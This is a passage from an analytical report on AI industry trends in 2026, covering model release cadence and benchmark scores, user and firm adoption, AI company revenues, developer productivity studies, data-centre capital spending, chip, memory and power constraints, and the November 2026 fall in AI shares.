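The two ways of counting can give very different results for the same company, as they do for Google. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) covered May to September, when Google kept updating its fast, cheap Flash models but did not release its flagship. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June, but the company later shelved it. When the article appeared, Google's best model ranked tenth on the Artificial Analysis index.

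The ECI scores show the same pattern. Google held the record in November 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.1. Epoch AI scored eight more Google models over the following nine months, and the best of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 157.1, a pace of 5.5 points a year and well under half that of the frontier. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored slightly lower than the version before it. Google was among the industry's most active companies by number of models, but its scores were falling behind the frontier. Its customers may have been less disappointed than the ranking suggests, since by August a Flash model was outscoring Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's most capable model from February.

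Google began to catch up in the autumn. It announced the first Gemini 4 model, Argon, on 30 September, then added Hydrogen for quick everyday work and Carbon for the hardest and longest projects. Neon, a model between those two, came out on 18 November. The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* counted it as the fourth Gemini 4 model in roughly seven weeks. Other companies were delaying models or calling for a slower pace at the time, but Google showed no sign of doing either. Artificial Analysis wrote that Google "continues to accelerate its release cadence".

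Not all four models released in those seven weeks were clear advances. Mint's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon with Carbon-level performance at 3x speed* notes that Neon replaced Argon, another of the four, in the Gemini app's menu. Hydrogen was never meant to be the most capable. Artificial Analysis found that Neon improved only slightly on Carbon and cost about 17% less per task. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* claims a 32% saving at the model's default setting. Either saving has to come from using fewer tokens, because Neon's price per token was higher than Carbon's promotional price at the time.

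Google still moved up the Artificial Analysis index, where Neon ranked third eleven weeks after the company's best model had ranked tenth. Google caught up with its rivals without raising the highest score. Its autumn releases are therefore good evidence against the claim that the industry had stopped releasing models, but much weaker evidence about whether the best models were improving faster.

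### From September to November

Google's rivals had not stopped either. These were the main releases after the summer:

| Date in 2026 | Release |
|---|---|
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), to selected customers first |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) |
| 30 September | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) announced |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) |
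| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) |
| 18 November | Gemini 4 Neon (Google) |

The list has a gap of almost six weeks between Argon and Fable 5.2. Google released other Gemini 4 models during that time, and OpenAI might have filled more of the gap if it hadn't shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Records usually come seven weeks apart, so a gap of this length is ordinary. Five models then came out in ten days, but that count may exaggerate the burst. If Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did, only four were distinct. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol are two sizes from a single launch, which gave OpenAI second place on the Artificial Analysis index. Neon was a small improvement on Carbon.

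The Artificial Analysis scores for these models can't be compared directly with those from the first half of the year, because Artificial Analysis moved to a new version of its index in September. Fable 5 led the old version in June with 64.9, while Neon placed third on the new one in November with 61. A chart that joined the two sets of scores would wrongly suggest that models had become worse.

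The ECI avoids that problem by refitting all its scores together, but a single new record is weak evidence of the pace. If Epoch AI's trend had continued unchanged, a new leader in mid-November would most likely have scored 168, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174. The bottom of that range is below Astra's score from September, and the top exceeds Gemini 3 Pro's score from the previous November by well over a year's progress. Several records in a row on the same side of the trend line would be much more informative than any one of them.

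In October The Information reported that developers were losing interest in the newest models. They could have had good reasons for this, even with capability rising as fast as ever. A developer who always used the leading model would have had to switch about every seven weeks and test their software again each time. Four of the 17 switches would have brought a gain of less than one point. By waiting eleven weeks after GPT-5.5 came out, the developer could have had the same ability from Terra at half the price.

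## How fast people and firms are taking up AI

Even if developers were losing interest in the newest models, AI could still be spreading among people content with older ones. This spread can be measured by the number of people who use AI, the share of firms that do, and the revenue of the companies that sell it. In the year to autumn 2026, ChatGPT's weekly users and the share of US firms using AI each grew by roughly half, and Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold.

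### ChatGPT's weekly users

OpenAI announces a new round number of users every few months. The Chinese technology site IT之家 collected these announcements in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). The growth rates below are calculated from them, with time counted in whole months.

| Period | Weekly users (millions) | Users added per month (millions) | Growth, as a multiple per year |
|---|---|---|---|
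| November 2023 to August 2024 | 100 to 200 | 11 | 2.5 |
| August 2024 to March 2025 | 200 to 500 | 43 | 4.8 |
| March to October 2025 | 500 to 800 | 43 | 2.2 |
| October 2025 to February 2026 | 800 to 900 | 25 | 1.4 |
| February to August 2026 | 900 to 1,000 | 17 | 1.2 |
| August to October 2026 | 1,000 to 1,200 | 100 | 3.0 |

ChatGPT gained 300 million users in the seven months to March 2025 and another 300 million in the next seven, although its growth rate fell by more than half. From October 2025 to September 2026, it grew from 800 million to 1.2 billion users. The number of users added per month fell only from 43 million to about 36 million, while the growth rate fell more sharply, from 2.2 times a year to about 1.5.

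Growth slowed and then jumped during the period this average covers. Until August 2026 ChatGPT was adding about 20 million users a month, less than half as many as before. The Information attributed the slowdown to users' dislike of GPT-5 and increased competition, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026). ChatGPT was nearing a billion weekly active users seven months later than OpenAI had projected. On 2 November, Adam Fry, OpenAI's head of consumer products, put the figure at 1.2 billion and claimed 200 million new users in two months, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026).

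The burst may have been less sudden than that. IT之家 dates ChatGPT's first billion to the end of August, but PYMNTS had reported on 29 July that it was already close. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), from two days later, was about OpenAI's models in general rather than ChatGPT alone. If ChatGPT took three months to grow from nearly a billion to 1.2 billion, the growth rate was about 2.1 times a year, still far above that of the preceding ten months. When OpenAI announced the billion, it lifted the message limits on ordinary text chats for free accounts and gave them a better model, according to Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*. This is a likely cause of the burst. On 2 December the company still gave the total as more than 1.2 billion, so the burst may already have ended.

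ChatGPT's growth may also have slowed for a time partly because its rivals gained users. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* reports that Google's Gemini app had a billion monthly users in August 2026, and that Meta had claimed more than a billion for its assistant the previous autumn. These monthly totals can't be compared with ChatGPT's weekly ones, because someone who opens an app once a month is counted in every monthly total but in only about one weekly total in four. They also can't be added together, because many people use more than one assistant.

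### The share of US firms

The best source on American firms is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. According to Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), the Bureau divides 1.2 million businesses into groups of 200,000 and surveys a different group every two weeks. Late in 2025 it was receiving about 20,000 responses each time.

From September 2023, the Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 3.7% to almost 10% in two years. In November 2025, the Bureau began asking about AI "in any of its business functions", and the share jumped to above 17%. A bakery that used ChatGPT to write job advertisements could have answered no to the first question and yes to the second.

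When the wording changed, the share jumped by 7.5 percentage points in manufacturing, a 159% increase, and by 10.6 points in professional services, a 47% increase. Neither adding a fixed number of points nor multiplying by a fixed factor would line up the old and new series in both industries. Poleg therefore leaves a gap between them in his chart and warns against reading the jump as growth in adoption.

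Each series is still useful by itself. On the old question, the share rose by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the question's last full year. On the broader question, it rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the latest reading, for 21 September to 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. That is a 42% rise in less than eleven months.

Kent Applied's chart also marks a change of wording, which might account for part of the rise. But the share had been climbing steadily. U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts it at 17% to 20% between December and early May, and TechInformed reports just over 21% for the second quarter. By summer it was about 22%. A single change of wording would cause only one jump, so at most the latest reading is in doubt.

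More firms are using AI than had expected to. In the surveys from December to May, between 20% and 23% of firms expected to be using AI six months later. The share using it in early October was already higher than that.

Concern about an earlier dip in these data also faded. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart in which AI use by large companies seemed to be falling. The dip was real but temporary. The old series had slowed in most large industries around the second quarter of 2025, as Allen also found. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, redrew the chart with the figures published in October 2026. In those figures, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees were using AI, after a steady rise since the broader series began.

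Other estimates are much higher because they count different things. More than half of American firms have fewer than five employees, and the Census figure gives each of them the same weight as a large corporation. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms were using AI at the turn of the year, or 32% when weighted by employment. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) put the share of businesses paying for AI above half in September 2026, using data from Ramp, a corporate card company. Ramp's customers are unlikely to be typical of all firms.

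### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Anthropic's revenue is now much better documented than OpenAI's, because on 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus for its stock-market listing, and a week later it added third-quarter results. An auditor has to approve the annual accounts in a prospectus, but not the quarterly ones. The table combines figures from ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026), Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) and The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). The figures for the first and last quarters of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 are calculated by subtraction.

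| Quarter | Revenue ($ billion) | Added since the previous quarter ($ billion) | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | 0.38 | | |
| Second, 2025 | 0.79 | 0.41 | 109% |
| Third, 2025 | 1.38 | 0.60 | 76% |
| Fourth, 2025 | 2.05 | 0.66 | 48% |
| First, 2026 | 4.73 | 2.69 | 132% |
| Second, 2026 | 11.56 | 6.82 | 144% |
| Third, 2026 | 16.96 | 5.40 | 47% |

Anthropic's revenue growth clearly slowed in the third quarter of 2026 and, unlike ChatGPT's growth in 2025, it slowed in both absolute and percentage terms. But growth had been just as slow at the end of 2025, shortly before the two fastest quarters in the table, so one slow quarter is poor evidence of a lasting change. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year.

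thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames the slower quarter mostly on competition. Users disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in summer, and he expects growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. If he is right about the competition, part of the spending that Anthropic missed went to other AI companies, and total demand slowed less than its own figures suggest. Anthropic itself warned investors that its pace of growth may not continue, because customers could spend less or switch to cheaper models.

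OpenAI has published nothing comparable, and press reports conflict. In July The Information reported that OpenAI expected $25 billion of revenue in 2026, after $10 billion in 2025. In late September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) near $70 billion. That is almost $6 billion a month, which is hard to reconcile with a forecast of $25 billion for the whole year. In both reports, though, OpenAI's revenue was growing much faster than its number of users.

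### Saturation or heavier use

A new technology often spreads along an S-shaped curve. If *N* people use it and at most *K* ever will, the simplest version of the curve is

growth per year = r × N × (1 − N/K),

where *r* is the initial growth rate. Growth is nearly exponential at first, while almost everyone is still a potential new user. The number of new users per year peaks when half of the eventual users have joined, and then it falls. This fall is what people mean by *saturation*. Percentage growth declines from the very beginning, so a falling percentage alone doesn't show that a market is nearly full.

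The Census data allow a better test. On such a curve, the ratio of current users to future users grows by the same factor every year. If every firm will eventually use AI, this is the ratio of firms using AI to firms not using it. That ratio rose by a factor of about 1.75 in the last year of the old question, and has been rising by a factor of about 1.65 a year on the broader question. The difference is too small to mean much, given the sampling error and the change in the question. American firms were therefore moving along the curve at nearly the same speed as before, and three-quarters of them were not yet using AI.

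ChatGPT's figures are harder to interpret because nobody knows how many users it could eventually attract. Its growth slowed before August 2026, as it would near the top of an S-curve, but it then added 200 million users in a few months, which a product close to its maximum does not normally do. Removing the message limits may have raised that maximum by attracting people who would not have used the restricted version.

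Saturation is easier to see where almost everyone already uses AI. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covers a Goldman Sachs survey of small firms that had been through the bank's training programme. The share using AI rose by 21 percentage points in the year to 2025 and by 9 in the year to 2026, when it reached 86%. Only 15% had fully built AI into their core operations, so the firms still had a lot of room to use it more.

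Large firms are rolling out AI agents more widely, according to *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries conducted for the consultancy McKinsey from 4 May to 8 June. Among organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, the share taking agents beyond the pilot stage (McKinsey calls this "scaling") rose from 27% to 40% in a year. Among smaller ones it stayed at 22%. The share of respondents whose organisations regularly used AI in some part of the business barely moved, from 88% to 89%. The results rely on employees' reports about their own organisations, and people interested in AI may have been more likely to answer. But with nearly 600 respondents from large organisations in 2026, a 13-point rise is too large to be chance alone.

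Anthropic's accounts are the clearest evidence of heavier use. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) lists net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers who were already paying a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Anthropic's total revenue grew about thirteenfold over twelve months. If both figures cover the same customers and dates, existing customers account for about two-thirds of the increase. The number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year also rose, from more than 950 to more than 11,900, though many of them probably started as smaller customers.

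ChatGPT's users were also paying more. In February 2026 OpenAI had more than 50 million individual subscribers and 9 million paying business users. By December the two groups together had passed 100 million, a rise of about 70% in ten months, while weekly users grew by a third. Even on the lower of the two revenue reports, OpenAI's expected revenue rose 2.5 times in a year when weekly users rose about 1.5 times.

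Spending is an imperfect measure of use, because prices change. Michael Chui of McKinsey says companies' token use has grown faster than the price per token has fallen. If so, heavier use explains most of the extra spending.

### Why output lags behind use

So far, this extra use has had little visible effect on companies' profits. In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents thought AI had made them more productive, but only 37% thought it had added to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. AI also reduced headcount less often than respondents had expected. In 2025, 32% expected it to reduce their organisation's headcount within a year, but in 2026, 14% reported that it had.

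In software, researchers can see where the gains get lost, because programmers leave a record of each stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code. They looked at three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that a developer supervises, and agents that work alone. They compared the change in output of each developer who took up a tool with that of a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, since many developers in the same year could have been using AI undetected.

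The table shows the combined effect of all three kinds of tool. A *commit* is a saved set of changes, a *pull request* is a request for colleagues to accept changes into a project, and a *release* is a finished version for others to use.

| Stage | Output after adopting the tools, as a multiple of before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
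| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers made 180% more commits but only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the work arriving from the stage before with effort by people, who have to review, test and make decisions. They estimate that code is a poor substitute for this effort, with an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 (1 is the dividing line above which an unlimited supply of one could make up for a shortage of the other). In their model, if people's effort stays fixed, even an unlimited supply of code can multiply the output of the next stage by no more than

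(1 − θ)^(−1/3),

where θ is the weight of the incoming work in that stage's output. If θ is one half, the limit is 1.26. AI could write a million times more code, and the next stage would still produce only 26% more.

Demirer and colleagues could not assign tools at random, so developers may have adopted them when they were about to do more work anyway. To guard against this, the researchers required the matched developers to have been active on the same date. The same method also showed very small effects for two coding tools without AI. Earlier evidence is mixed. One randomised trial in 2025 found that AI agents made experienced developers 19% slower, though it tested older tools.

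Since the middle of 2025, more new apps had appeared in Apple's and Google's app stores and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen. Many of the extra apps had almost no users. They may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet.

The study probably understates the gains inside companies, because it covers public projects and misses software that firms write for themselves. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy a piece of software because it could build its own with coding agents.

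The evidence so far fits both a delay and a permanent bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues followed developers for about 30 weeks after they adopted a tool, too short a time to show the effects of a slow reorganisation. If firms only need time to reorganise, releases and profits should begin to catch up over the next few years, but if human review is the limit, they will stay behind until AI can do the reviewing too. McKinsey's results are weak evidence of a delay. Nearly three-quarters of the organisations gaining most from AI had fundamentally redesigned how they work, compared with a quarter of the others. But these high performers were only 6% of respondents, the same share as in 2025, and organisations that profit from AI may find it easier to justify a redesign.

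By mid-2026 there was little sign that weak results were reducing demand for better models, though they eventually could. In McKinsey's survey, 60% of respondents expected their organisation to invest more in AI over the next year. One in five said their organisation was already limiting its use of AI because of cost.

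## Spending on AI and the shortage of chips and power

Cost was holding some customers back, but the companies that supply the computing power were still spending more. Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together had capital spending of more than $210 billion between July and September 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That was a record, and 84% more than a year earlier. *Capital spending* is money for things that last for years, here mainly data centres and the computers inside them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from such companies, so this spending helps determine how much they can train, and how many customers they can serve, a year or more later.

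### Record spending with slower growth

| Year | Capital spending of the four ($ billion) | Increase ($ billion) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 250 | | |
| 2025 | about 410 | 160 | 64% |
| 2026, company forecasts | 720 to 740 | 310 to 330 | 76% to 80% |
| 2027, Fitzgerald's expectation | about 1,000 | about 270 | about 37% |

The 2024 figure is calculated from Fitzgerald's remark that spending in the third quarter of 2026 equalled 84% of spending in all of 2024. The 2025 total comes from the Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026), which used figures from the Financial Times. The companies have not yet given totals for 2027, but Amazon says it will spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet expects a significant increase.

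Spending accelerated in 2026. A trillion dollars in 2027 would be another record by a wide margin, but spending would have grown at half the 2026 rate and by fewer dollars than in 2026. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) cites a higher Bank of America estimate of up to $1,163 billion for the largest cloud companies. If that estimate covers the same four companies, the dollar increase would be the largest yet, but growth would still slow to about 60%.

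Growth in quarterly spending may already be slowing. Fitzgerald's totals imply that the four companies spent roughly $133 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $172 billion in the second and $210 billion in the third, so growth fell from about 30% to 22%. Their forecasts for the year leave $205 billion to $225 billion for the fourth quarter, which would be little or no growth. This comparison is rough because Fitzgerald counts Amazon's finance leases, while Amazon's forecast covers cash spending. Alphabet would still have to increase its spending from $51 billion in the third quarter to at least $63 billion in the fourth to reach its forecast.

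Microsoft's spending grew more slowly than the others'. It spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter, about 30% more than a year earlier but less than the $50.7 billion analysts had expected, according to ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*. Fitzgerald says that Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity, but the Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) says that it kept its forecast. Fitzgerald is probably right, since EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives a total of $720 billion to $740 billion, and the four companies' forecasts add up to that only if Microsoft's is $170 billion.

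These totals are an imperfect measure of spending on AI. Only $51 billion of Amazon's $79 billion in the third quarter went to its cloud division. The totals also leave out a growing number of other buyers, whose purchases appear in the accounts of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October, up 103% from a year earlier. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), data-centre sales to the largest cloud companies grew by 71%, while sales to smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses almost tripled.

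Nvidia also expects slower sales growth, from a higher level. It forecasts 75% growth for its next financial year, which begins in late January 2027. For the current quarter it forecasts sales of about $130 billion, 12% more than last quarter, but this quarter is a week longer, so weekly sales would rise by only about 4%. These forecasts may be cautious, since in August Nvidia predicted sales of $108 billion for last quarter and the actual figure was $115.8 billion.

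### From money to computing power

To add computing power, a company needs chips, a building and electricity in the same place, and it has to wait for whichever takes longest. Nvidia has to reserve the memory and factory capacity for its chips years ahead. At the end of October it had committed to buy $390 billion worth, of which $69 billion is due by late January 2027, $203 billion in the following year and $118 billion after that.

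Data centres take longer to build than chips take to install. Meta has taken a 20% share in two data-centre projects that are expected to cost $41 billion in total. It will begin leasing the Texas site in 2028 and the Louisiana site in 2029. Once a site has power, the remaining work can be quick. Nvidia says its largest customers got the first systems of its newest generation, Vera Rubin, running in about a month. Training a model on them and testing it then takes months more.

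One quarter's capital spending buys computing power that arrives at very different times. About 65% of what Alphabet spent on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, much of which could be working within months. The other 35% went on data centres, which could take one to three years to fill with working machines. Alphabet also had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, equal to 18 quarters of capital spending at the latest rate.

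Because of these delays, the record third quarter mostly reflects decisions companies made before OpenAI's pause in August. If a company had decided in the autumn to build fewer data centres, that would mainly reduce its capacity in 2028 and 2029.

Computing power would also keep growing if spending stopped rising, because most of the older machines would still be running. The four companies' spending from 2024 to 2026 adds up to about $1,390 billion. Spending another $730 billion in 2027, the same as in 2026, would raise that total by 53%. Capacity would grow more slowly than before, which matters if, as Ord argues, each equal gain in ability requires multiplying compute by the same factor.

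### Memory and chips

AI processors need large amounts of fast memory close by, because a processor does no useful work while it waits for data. Memory was short by late 2026. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $119 billion in the spring to $279 billion in the summer, and then to $390 billion. Nvidia attributed the latest rise mainly to memory contracts lasting several years. The shortage also affected other chipmakers. Intel's data-centre revenue rose by 78%, but the company gave a weak forecast, which IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Stock Tumbles Alongside Qualcomm, Pushing Nasdaq to Its Worst Session* (2026) linked to a lack of memory.

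Shortages raise prices, so the same money buys less. Nvidia has been absorbing higher costs on existing orders and plans new prices for its next financial year, though it has not said how much they will change. For example, if spending rose by 37% in 2027 and equipment prices rose by 10%, the amount of equipment bought would rise by only about 25%. Newer chips do more calculation for the money, so computing capacity would grow faster than the amount of equipment.

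Supply, more than demand, appears to be holding back the build-out. When demand is weak, machines stand idle and rents fall, but companies that rent out AI chips reported the opposite. CoreWeave, one of the largest, said it was largely sold out through 2027, with about ten times as much demand as available capacity, according to CNA's *CoreWeave targets 2028 profitability as AI demand surges*. CoreWeave was trying to reassure investors at the time, and the tenfold figure could count the same demand more than once because a customer may ask several suppliers for chips. CoreWeave's signed contracts are better evidence of demand. They rose from $104 billion to $132.5 billion in three months, and the new total equals about nine years of revenue at its current rate.

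Its smaller rival Nebius had customers but lacked the machines to serve them. CNA's *Nebius pares back 2026 revenue forecast on capacity delays, shares slump* (2026) reports that some capacity other firms were due to provide in 2026 had slipped to the first half of 2027, which put Nebius about two months behind its revenue target. This slippage and the late deliveries at Microsoft are direct evidence of a supply limit, though the known delays last months rather than years.

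### Electricity and permission to build

A large data centre can use as much electricity as a city, so the local grid operator has to check that it can supply the power before approving a connection. Texas, one of the main places companies want to build, stopped giving these approvals in August 2026. Governor Greg Abbott described this as a pause on all new data centres, but the state's main grid operator, ERCOT, said it could refuse only connections of 75 megawatts or more. The pause therefore did not cover smaller sites, projects with their own power plants or parts of the state outside ERCOT's grid.

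Texas Governor Greg Abbott's August order to pause data centre approvals could delay about 300 large data centres, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). If each had requested at least 75 megawatts, the order held up at least 22.5 gigawatts, enough for more than five million homes. The capacity actually lost is probably much smaller, because developers often apply for more sites than they build.

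On 21 September Abbott closed part of the gap by telling the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres too, including the air and water permits that a site with its own power plant may need. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers* (2026) says the pause will last until the state has audited the energy and water use of more than 400 data centres. ERCOT expected to finish its audit in December. But The National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order has no fixed end date, and that the timing of approvals will depend on what the agencies do after the audits. Abbott also wants the legislature, which meets in January, to make data centres pay for the power lines they need and to phase out some of their tax breaks.

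Voters outside Texas also backed limits on data centres in the November midterm elections, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026). A developer can avoid a local *moratorium*, a temporary ban on new projects in one county or town, more easily than a statewide pause, by building somewhere else. Many local moratoriums together would leave fewer places to go. CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, expected "a pacing issue" across the industry as companies spent more time winning over communities, but no material change in how CoreWeave builds.

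All of these measures affect sites that are still waiting for approval. They are very unlikely to have delayed any model released in 2026, because those models ran on machines already in place, but they could reduce the computing power available from about 2028.

### How much computing power goes into training

More data centres do not automatically mean larger training runs. In *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (2024), Epoch AI found that the compute used to train leading models was growing by a factor of four to five each year. Spending has grown far more slowly. A budget that rises 1.8 times cannot pay for four times as much compute unless chips become more efficient, runs last longer or a single model gets a larger share of the machines. None of these can make up the difference indefinitely.

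By 2025 the trend held for some companies and not others. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 calculations and that training xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26, which is growth of nearly four times a year. But if its estimate of 6 × 10^25 for GPT-5 is right, the training compute for OpenAI's flagship models had grown by only about 1.5 times a year since GPT-4, or 2.5 times at the top of the estimate's range. GPT-5 still kept up with the capability trend, so slower growth in the compute for one training run doesn't necessarily mean slower progress.

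Estimates of the computing power used in training are lacking for the leading closed models of 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish how many chips they used or for how long, and reinforcement learning has made the total harder to infer from a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. Outsiders can see that the industry is buying more computing power than ever, but they can't tell whether the largest training runs are still growing at the old rate.

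### The fall in AI shares in November 2026

Investors became less confident in the AI build-out during the autumn. On 5 November the Nasdaq index fell by 5.5%, its largest one-day fall since April 2025, and a fund that tracks American chip companies fell by 12%. By the end of the month the Nasdaq-100, a technology-heavy index of large companies, was about 17% below its October record, according to The Business Times' *Nasdaq-100 slides into correction as AI doubts and inflation collide* (2026).

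The damage was very uneven. The figures below, for November up to the Thanksgiving holiday, come from 聯合新聞網's *黃仁勳復職也沒用？*.

| Company | Business | Change in share price |
|---|---|---|
| Sandisk | memory | down nearly half |
| Nebius | renting out AI chips | down 45% |
| Nvidia, Marvell, Micron | chips and memory | each down more than 25% |
| CoreWeave | renting out AI chips | down 22% |
| Alphabet | search, cloud and AI models | down 2.4% |
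| Amazon, Meta | retail and cloud; social media | roughly unchanged |

(Nvidia recovered slightly to finish the month 24.5% down, according to 中财网's *AI可持续疑虑重创科技股 11月成18年最差* (2026).)

Shares in makers of chips and memory, and in companies that rent out AI chips, fell much further than those of Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. This would be expected if investors were betting on slower building, because those three have other large businesses. The table understates how far the three fell, though, because much of their decline came a few days earlier. Alphabet fell by more than 12% on 29 October, the day after it reported a weak profit and heavy spending.

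The fall in share prices is weak evidence about the technology, because doubts about AI were only part of the cause. Inflation had reached 3.8%, borrowing had become more expensive, and the Democrats' victory in the midterms raised the prospect of stricter regulation. Hedge funds that had bought AI shares with borrowed money then had to sell as prices dropped. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also resigned and returned within days.

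The companies that updated their plans during the sell-off did not cut them. On 10 November, CoreWeave raised the lower end of its 2026 spending forecast by $2 billion, making the range $37 billion to $39 billion. Two days later, Nebius raised its forecast from at most $25 billion to about $27 billion and planned to spend $40 billion to $45 billion in 2027. Nvidia raised its growth forecast on 17 November. Analysts, however, were trimming their estimates of the build-out while customers queued for chips, according to *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026).

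Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta had given their forecasts in October, before the worst of the falls. Their next quarterly results were not due until the new year, so it was not yet clear whether the falls would change their plans. Microsoft's $5 billion cut came before November, and Fitzgerald attributes it to late deliveries rather than doubts about demand.

Falling share prices could still slow construction, because these companies no longer pay for it entirely from profits. Over the year to September, the four had $62 billion left after capital spending, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Alphabet's cash flow was negative $9.1 billion in the third quarter, when it borrowed $28.7 billion and raised $12.4 billion by selling shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). Lower share prices and higher interest rates make such funding more expensive.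 CoreWeave, which had $46.9 billion of debt, said it would not issue unsecured bonds at current yields, though it expected to need less than $5 billion in additional capital through 2027.

### What spending says about insiders' expectations

The people who approve these budgets know more than the public about unreleased models and customers' plans. If they saw progress stalling, the argument goes, they would not commit hundreds of billions of dollars to machines that lose value within a few years. Record spending would then show that they expect no slowdown. Their spending is better evidence than their public statements because they would lose a great deal of money if they were wrong.

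But much of the money comes from companies that do not need to have the best model. Amazon justifies its $220 billion in spending by pointing to its cloud business, which it believes can grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. It can achieve that growth by renting machines to whoever wants them.

A lot of computing power also goes into running existing models. Google's models were processing almost 32 billion tokens a minute in October, four times as many as a year earlier, while Alphabet's capital spending roughly doubled. Meta called its new AI app, Muse, "very compute-intensive to run". This demand could keep data centres full for years after models stopped improving. None of the four companies discloses how its spending is split between training models and running them.

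Rivalry weakens the inference further. Suppose that a company would waste an amount *W* on unneeded data centres if progress stalled, and lose an amount *L* to its competitors if progress continued and it had not built them. Building is then the better choice whenever the chance of continued progress is greater than

W / (W + L).

If falling behind would cost three times as much as overbuilding, this threshold is 25%, so a board could think a stall more likely than not and still approve the budget. The spending would then be better evidence of the board's fear of losing than of its expectations.

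Some of the money was also committed well in advance. Much of Alphabet's $924 billion in purchase commitments would be hard to cancel, so its spending in 2027 will partly reflect what it believed in 2025 and 2026. New commitments are better evidence of what companies expect now. Nvidia's rose by $111 billion between late July and late October, while OpenAI was pausing some of its training and Amodei was calling for a slower pace. Nvidia evidently did not expect these events to greatly reduce demand for its chips before 2029. However, Nvidia is not a neutral source, because it supports part of that demand itself. It has guaranteed up to $118 billion of other companies' obligations, most of it for a data-centre campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI.

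## Research papers and what the laboratories no longer publish

Company budgets measure spending on AI research, while published papers are a public record of some of its results. The number of papers has grown for years, but the growth rate depends heavily on which ones are counted.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review of the field, covers English-language journal articles, conference papers and preprints. NeurIPS, the best-attended AI conference, reports its submission numbers in *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The company MoClaw counted papers in three AI categories on arXiv, a website where researchers post their work, usually before peer review.

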